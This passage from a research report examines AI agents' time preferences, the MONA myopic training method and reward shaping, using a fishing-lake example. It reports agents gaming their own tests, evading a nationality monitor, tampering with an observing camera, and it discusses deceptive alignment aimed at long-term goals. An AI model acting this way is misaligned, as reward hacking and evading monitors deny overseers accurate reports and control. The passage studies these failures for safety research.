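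If these answers carried over to the energy reserve, the models would be far too patient for impatience to explain why they drain it, and poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth would be the better explanation. There are good reasons to doubt that they do. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the preference as unstable across contexts. Step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the choices of most models, including several designed to reason at length, didn't depend on delay and reward in the way any normal form of discounting requires.

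These questions may also not measure the model's own patience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model, asked how it arrived at its answers, says that it has no preferences of its own and estimated the discount rate that people commonly show in such experiments. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but a model that imitates typical survey answers could produce a smooth discount curve without applying it to anything else. *EconEvals* (2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by asking the model to choose for a user. Some versions also specify the interest rate the user wants the model to apply, which tests whether the model can follow a given time preference.

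Another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues measures competence more than patience. They offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some versions set a deadline of between one and five years. Only the smaller sum can arrive before the deadline. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, chose the larger one about half the time. GPT-5.4 Mini was one of the few models to answer correctly in at least 95% of cases, yet groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents drained the energy reserve in all ten runs at ρ = 1.2. Understanding a deadline in a single choice is evidently much easier than predicting the effect of many small withdrawals on a resource that regrows.

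*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* provides the best available evidence on whether models' survey answers predict how they play games. Abels and colleagues gave three models ten established tests and five new ones, all measuring concern for other people and for the environment, and had them play three games, including one with a shared resource. The models valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own on the tests, but gave them almost no weight in the games. This discrepancy remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so difficulty in planning ahead cannot fully explain it. None of the tests measured time preference, but there is no obvious reason to expect answers about taking money now or later to predict play any better.

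Abels and colleagues model the players with one parameter for discounting and another for how often a player looks only one round ahead. Estimating both from play is better than inferring a single γ from the level of a reserve. However, Abels and colleagues warn that the method cannot uniquely separate what a player values from how well it makes decisions. A low contribution to the group could result from little concern for others, heavy discounting or limited planning, and different combinations of these can fit the same choices.

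Changing a model's patience directly might show whether the agents deplete the reserve because they are impatient or because they misunderstand how it regrows. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a technique called steering, adding a calculated pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activations while it was answering. This multiplied the odds that the model would prefer a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4, though stronger steering made its writing worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to questions in which a user asks whether to take money now or later. Researchers could steer the agents in the energy experiment and leave everything else unchanged. If impatience is the cause, more patient agents should preserve the reserve. If the agents misunderstand regrowth, steering should make little difference, but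 giving them the full growth rule should help.

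## Myopic training as a safety measure: can an agent be short-sighted and still conserve?

In most of the cases so far, giving the future no weight has been a fault. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, want to build agents that do this because they worry about long plans, including plans that overseers could not understand. An agent that gains nothing from later steps has no reason to follow a plan that takes many steps to produce a reward, but it also has no reason to leave fish in a lake for later.

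### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on this idea, describes an agent that can press a button for a reward of +1 in the current episode (one complete run of a task) and −10 in the next. An agent that presses every time gets −9 per episode from the second one on, while an agent that never presses gets 0. With ordinary discounting, pressing is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is below 0.1. The goal in the essay is nevertheless an agent that reliably presses.

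Conserving a shared resource means giving up reward now for more reward later, and deception can have the same structure. An AI system with aims its developers would reject might behave well during training, giving up some progress on those aims, so that it could pursue them after release. An agent that always takes the immediate reward would not make that trade.

Taking a ton of fish from the lake has the same payoff structure as pressing the button. The agent gains one ton now and, as long as the lake has 50 tons or fewer left, loses two tons next month. This later loss is smaller than the button's, so the threshold is γ = 0.5 instead of 0.1, but an agent that presses the button because its γ is zero also empties the lake. A designer who wants the agent to press the button without emptying the lake has to give it some other reason to spare fish.

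### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises the average of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

where s₀ and a₀ are the current state and action. Under MONA, it maximises only

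rᴵ(s₀, a₀) + rᴬ(s₀, a₀).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Both are given at the current step, and training never credits an action with later rewards. *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of the method's inventors, describes the method as optimising actions against a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

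MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to score well in a way the designer would not want. An ordinary agent can learn a pointless-looking first step because it leads to reward later, whereas a MONA agent gets credit for that step only if the overseer thinks it is useful.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which it had to check against those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, so its measured score was high but its programs did badly on independent tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. In the second setting, a model judged loan applications and was not supposed to consider nationality. After ordinary training, its decisions depended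 on nationality even though a monitor penalised any mention of it, while the MONA model's decisions did not. In the third setting, a small grid world, agents with a long horizon interfered with the camera that watched them and collected a reward twice, while agents with a horizon of one step did the task as intended.

In the grid world, a longer horizon made interference more likely. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very inaccurate approval, there were some horizons at which it did the task well without interfering.

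The protection failed when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished each application, and the outcome served as approval for the first step. Nationality then affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the overseer should judge whether a step looks sensible, without waiting to see how it turns out.

MONA has drawbacks too. It can't prevent harm done by a single high-scoring action, and the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues intended it for much more capable systems whose behaviour people could no longer check reliably, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

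*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the grid world. In the original data, the agent hacked its reward in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and never under MONA with exact approval, where it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with predictions from a small trained model. The best agent trained this way never hacked its reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had also trained for about 1,500 steps instead of roughly a million, and an agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to hack its reward. The experiment suggests that good approval is hard to replace, but it leaves open whether imperfect approval is safe.

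### Putting next month's fish into this month's reward

None of these experiments involved a resource that grows back. But Farquhar and colleagues call approval a kind of reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide an agent's learning, and the theory of shaping shows what approval a myopic agent would need in order to conserve. Early attempts at shaping often went wrong, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) recalls, because the extra rewards changed which behaviour was best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each reward

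F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. For an agent that maximises the discounted return, these additions cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s′) in one step and loses Φ(s′) in the next, which counts γ times as much. Over an endless task with bounded potentials, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no action can change that. The best behaviour is therefore the same as before.

A myopic agent ignores the next step's loss, so that loss doesn't cancel the γΦ(s′) it gains now. It maximises r + γΦ(s′), since Φ(s) is already fixed when it chooses. If Φ is the true long-run value of each state, a perfect planner with discount factor γ would maximise the same quantity, so the myopic agent makes the planner's choice.

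Computer scientists use the same fact to speed up learning. With this potential, a standard method for calculating long-run values finishes in a single round (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a rough estimate of value to shorten the horizon, which sped up learning in a simulated hopping task.

Suppose the lake has one user with γ = 0 and an overseer with γ = 0.9. The overseer values a full lake at 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 tons. It values an empty lake at zero and a stock of 80 tons at 480, because the user can take 30 now and 50 in every later month. The shaped rewards in a full lake are as follows.

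| Catch (tons) | Stock next month (tons) | Value of that stock today, γΦ(s′) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 450 | −50 |
| 40 | 100 | 450 | −10 |
| 50 | 100 | 450 | 0 |
| 60 | 80 | 432 | −8 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −400 |

The myopic user takes 50 tons. The 51st ton would add one ton to the catch and remove two from next month's stock, which are worth 2γ = 1.8 tons today, so it lowers the reward by 0.8. In effect, the overseer deducts the user cost, which a myopic user would otherwise ignore, from the reward. The user is as short-sighted as before. Only Φ accounts for future stock, so if the overseer stopped adding the shaping term, the user would take all 100 tons.

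The overseer doesn't need exact long-run values here. If Φ is the number of tons in the lake, a ton left behind is still worth 1.8 and the user still takes 50. Mistakes about the lake itself matter more. If the overseer forgot the cap and gave a reward of 1.8 for every ton left in the water, the user would leave all 100 tons and never catch a fish. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes the general problem that people often reward something useful only as a means, such as fish in the water, as if it were the goal. Conversely, if the overseer believed that spared fish increase by only 10% a month, a ton left behind would seem to be worth 0.99 tons, and the overseer would approve of taking everything.

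The overseer also has to know the current stock. Suppose it approves a catch of 50 tons every month because the lake is normally full. If disease cuts the stock to 60 tons, the user leaves 10, which grow to 20, and takes all 20 the next month.

An overseer could wait a month and count the fish instead of predicting how they regrow. Ng and colleagues' formula allows this, since s′ can be the stock that the overseer observes. MONA does not, because the reward would then depend on the outcome and the agent would have a reason to influence the count. That risk may be small in a simple lake. But in general an overseer that learns from outcomes gives up some of MONA's protection, and one that relies on prediction needs a good model of regrowth, which people often lack. The participants in Moxnes's experiment overfished a stock that they managed alone, so as overseers they would probably have approved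 too large a catch.

### Many harmless steps

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues object that MONA limits each agent's horizon separately, while the damage to a shared resource builds up across agents. A population can cause long-term harm through steps that each look harmless, as the groups sharing the energy reserve did.

The objection applies even to a single agent, since one myopic user is enough to empty the lake. But having more users makes the overseer's task harder. An overseer that looks at one user at a time may approve a catch of 50 tons because the lake can replace it. If it approves the same catch for five users, they empty the lake.

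Approval can include the damage to everyone. With five users and γ = 0.9, a ton left in the lake is worth 1.8 tons to the group, but only 0.36 to the user who spared it if they share the fish equally. A user therefore gets more reward by taking the ton if their approval term Φ counts only their own later catches, but by leaving it if Φ counts the whole group's.

Even using the group's value doesn't fully solve the problem. If the other four users ask for the whole lake, one user's restraint saves no fish, so asking for everything remains the best reply.

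A penalty on each user's own catch closes this gap. Each user can take ten tons freely, and every ton after that deducts 1.8 tons from that user's reward. Each extra ton therefore means a net loss of 0.8 tons, whatever the others do, so nobody gains by catching more than ten. The penalty also determines how to divide the 50 tons, which the group's value does not. Any penalty above one ton per extra ton would work, but the free allowance has to shrink when the stock does. This scheme bases approval on the action itself, as MONA does, and resembles a fishing quota with a fine.

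Neither side has tested its case directly. The models in the energy experiment had not gone through MONA training, and nobody judged their steps. The experiment is good evidence that small, reasonable-looking requests can drain a shared reserve, but it is little evidence of what an overseer could prevent. Farquhar and colleagues studied single agents without a renewable resource. The reply follows from the arithmetic only if the overseer knows the stock, its regrowth and the number of users.

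The closest evidence comes from agents that were not myopic. Caftory and colleagues' learned rewards and the fines from envious agents both made apple harvests sustainable, which shows that an immediate signal can protect a resource. However, the learned rewards came from comparing finished episodes, a kind of outcome-based feedback that MONA avoids. The objection therefore seems to be right about myopic agents without a far-sighted overseer, but unproven against MONA.

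The overseer may also be short-sighted. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses "myopia" to mean training AI systems on what users like in the moment, and describes this as a risk to the long-term welfare of individuals and society. This kind of approval would add no foresight in the lake example, because a fisher asked to rate this month's catch would probably give 100 tons the highest mark.

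### Does myopic training produce a myopic agent?

Both the objection and the reply assume that an agent trained on one-step rewards cares only about one step. *Open Problems with Myopia* separates myopic training from myopic cognition, or how the agent actually makes decisions, and warns that myopic training may not produce myopic cognition. Training selects for behaviour, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that could all do as well as possible under the same selection, including one in which the AI wants something it can get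 only by having influence after its release.

*Non-myopia stories* collects six arguments for why an AI might come to care about the future although its training gives it no reason to. It uses "myopic" more loosely than this report does, to mean caring only about the current episode, however many steps that has. In its example, an AI is trained each day on the number of stamps it collected that day. The AI might learn the goal "collect stamps" because that is simpler than "collect stamps until midnight". It might imitate people, who plan ahead. If it had learned a slightly wrong goal, caring about the future might even raise its score by giving it a reason to do what its trainers want for now.

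A myopic agent might also help tomorrow's copy of itself if it assumes that yesterday's copy did the same. *Open Problems with Myopia* applies this reasoning to the button. An agent that believes its predecessor chose exactly as it does will compare 0 for refraining with −9 for pressing, so it refrains even though it cares only about the current episode.

These arguments are mostly conceptual. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, identifies deception in pursuit of a long-term goal as the greatest concern. It adds that researchers had seen training produce unintended goals, but not yet long-term ones.

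One of the six arguments applies directly to MONA. If the reward is a person's estimate of an action's later effects, an agent can score well by learning to make the same estimate. On the lake this is what the overseer wants, because an agent that predicts approval correctly has in effect worked out next month's stock. But such an agent is myopic only in how training credits its actions. It has learned to predict the future, and it is an open question whether it would ever use those predictions for its own aims.

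The last of the arguments has experimental support. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, trained agents with γ = 0 to play a game against their own previous actions. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. This is the choice between taking and sparing a ton with the rewards halved, so the threshold is still γ = 0.5. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5, but a myopic agent should defect.

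Simple learning programs did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which an outer program regularly replaces the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth. This often led many agents to cooperate, especially in large populations. Each agent's learning rule still ignored later rewards, but the outer program selected agents with good results, and these tended to be the ones that had cooperated a step earlier. *Non-myopia stories* points out that developers do something similar when they try many versions of a system and keep the best, but it leaves open whether such selection is strong enough to matter.

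Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes failed without any outer program. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, which it could not see, cooperation tended to coincide with a reward of 0 and defection with −0.5. The agent therefore credited its current action with the reward earned by the previous one. A fisher who can see the stock before each catch would probably avoid this mistake, because they could compare different catches from the same stock.

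This kind of failure would help conserve the fish, but it is a safety problem because an agent that was supposed to ignore the future has started to invest in it. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the game at every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of the simple learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. The method did not work well in a simulation of news recommendations.

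In the lake example, context swapping would move each fisher to another lake before the fish they spared could multiply, and somebody else would catch those fish. Swapping makes agents more reliably myopic by removing the sole owner's reason to conserve, so all of the restraint would have to come from the overseer.

Researchers could also use the lake to test whether an agent trained with approval is still myopic. They could train the agent with approval until it takes 50 tons a month, then tell it that approval has ended and that fish left in the lake now triple. If the agent understands the new rules and is strictly myopic, it should take all 100 tons. If it cares about later catches, it should take 67 tons and leave about 33, enough to refill the lake. If it still takes 50, it is probably repeating what it learned in training.
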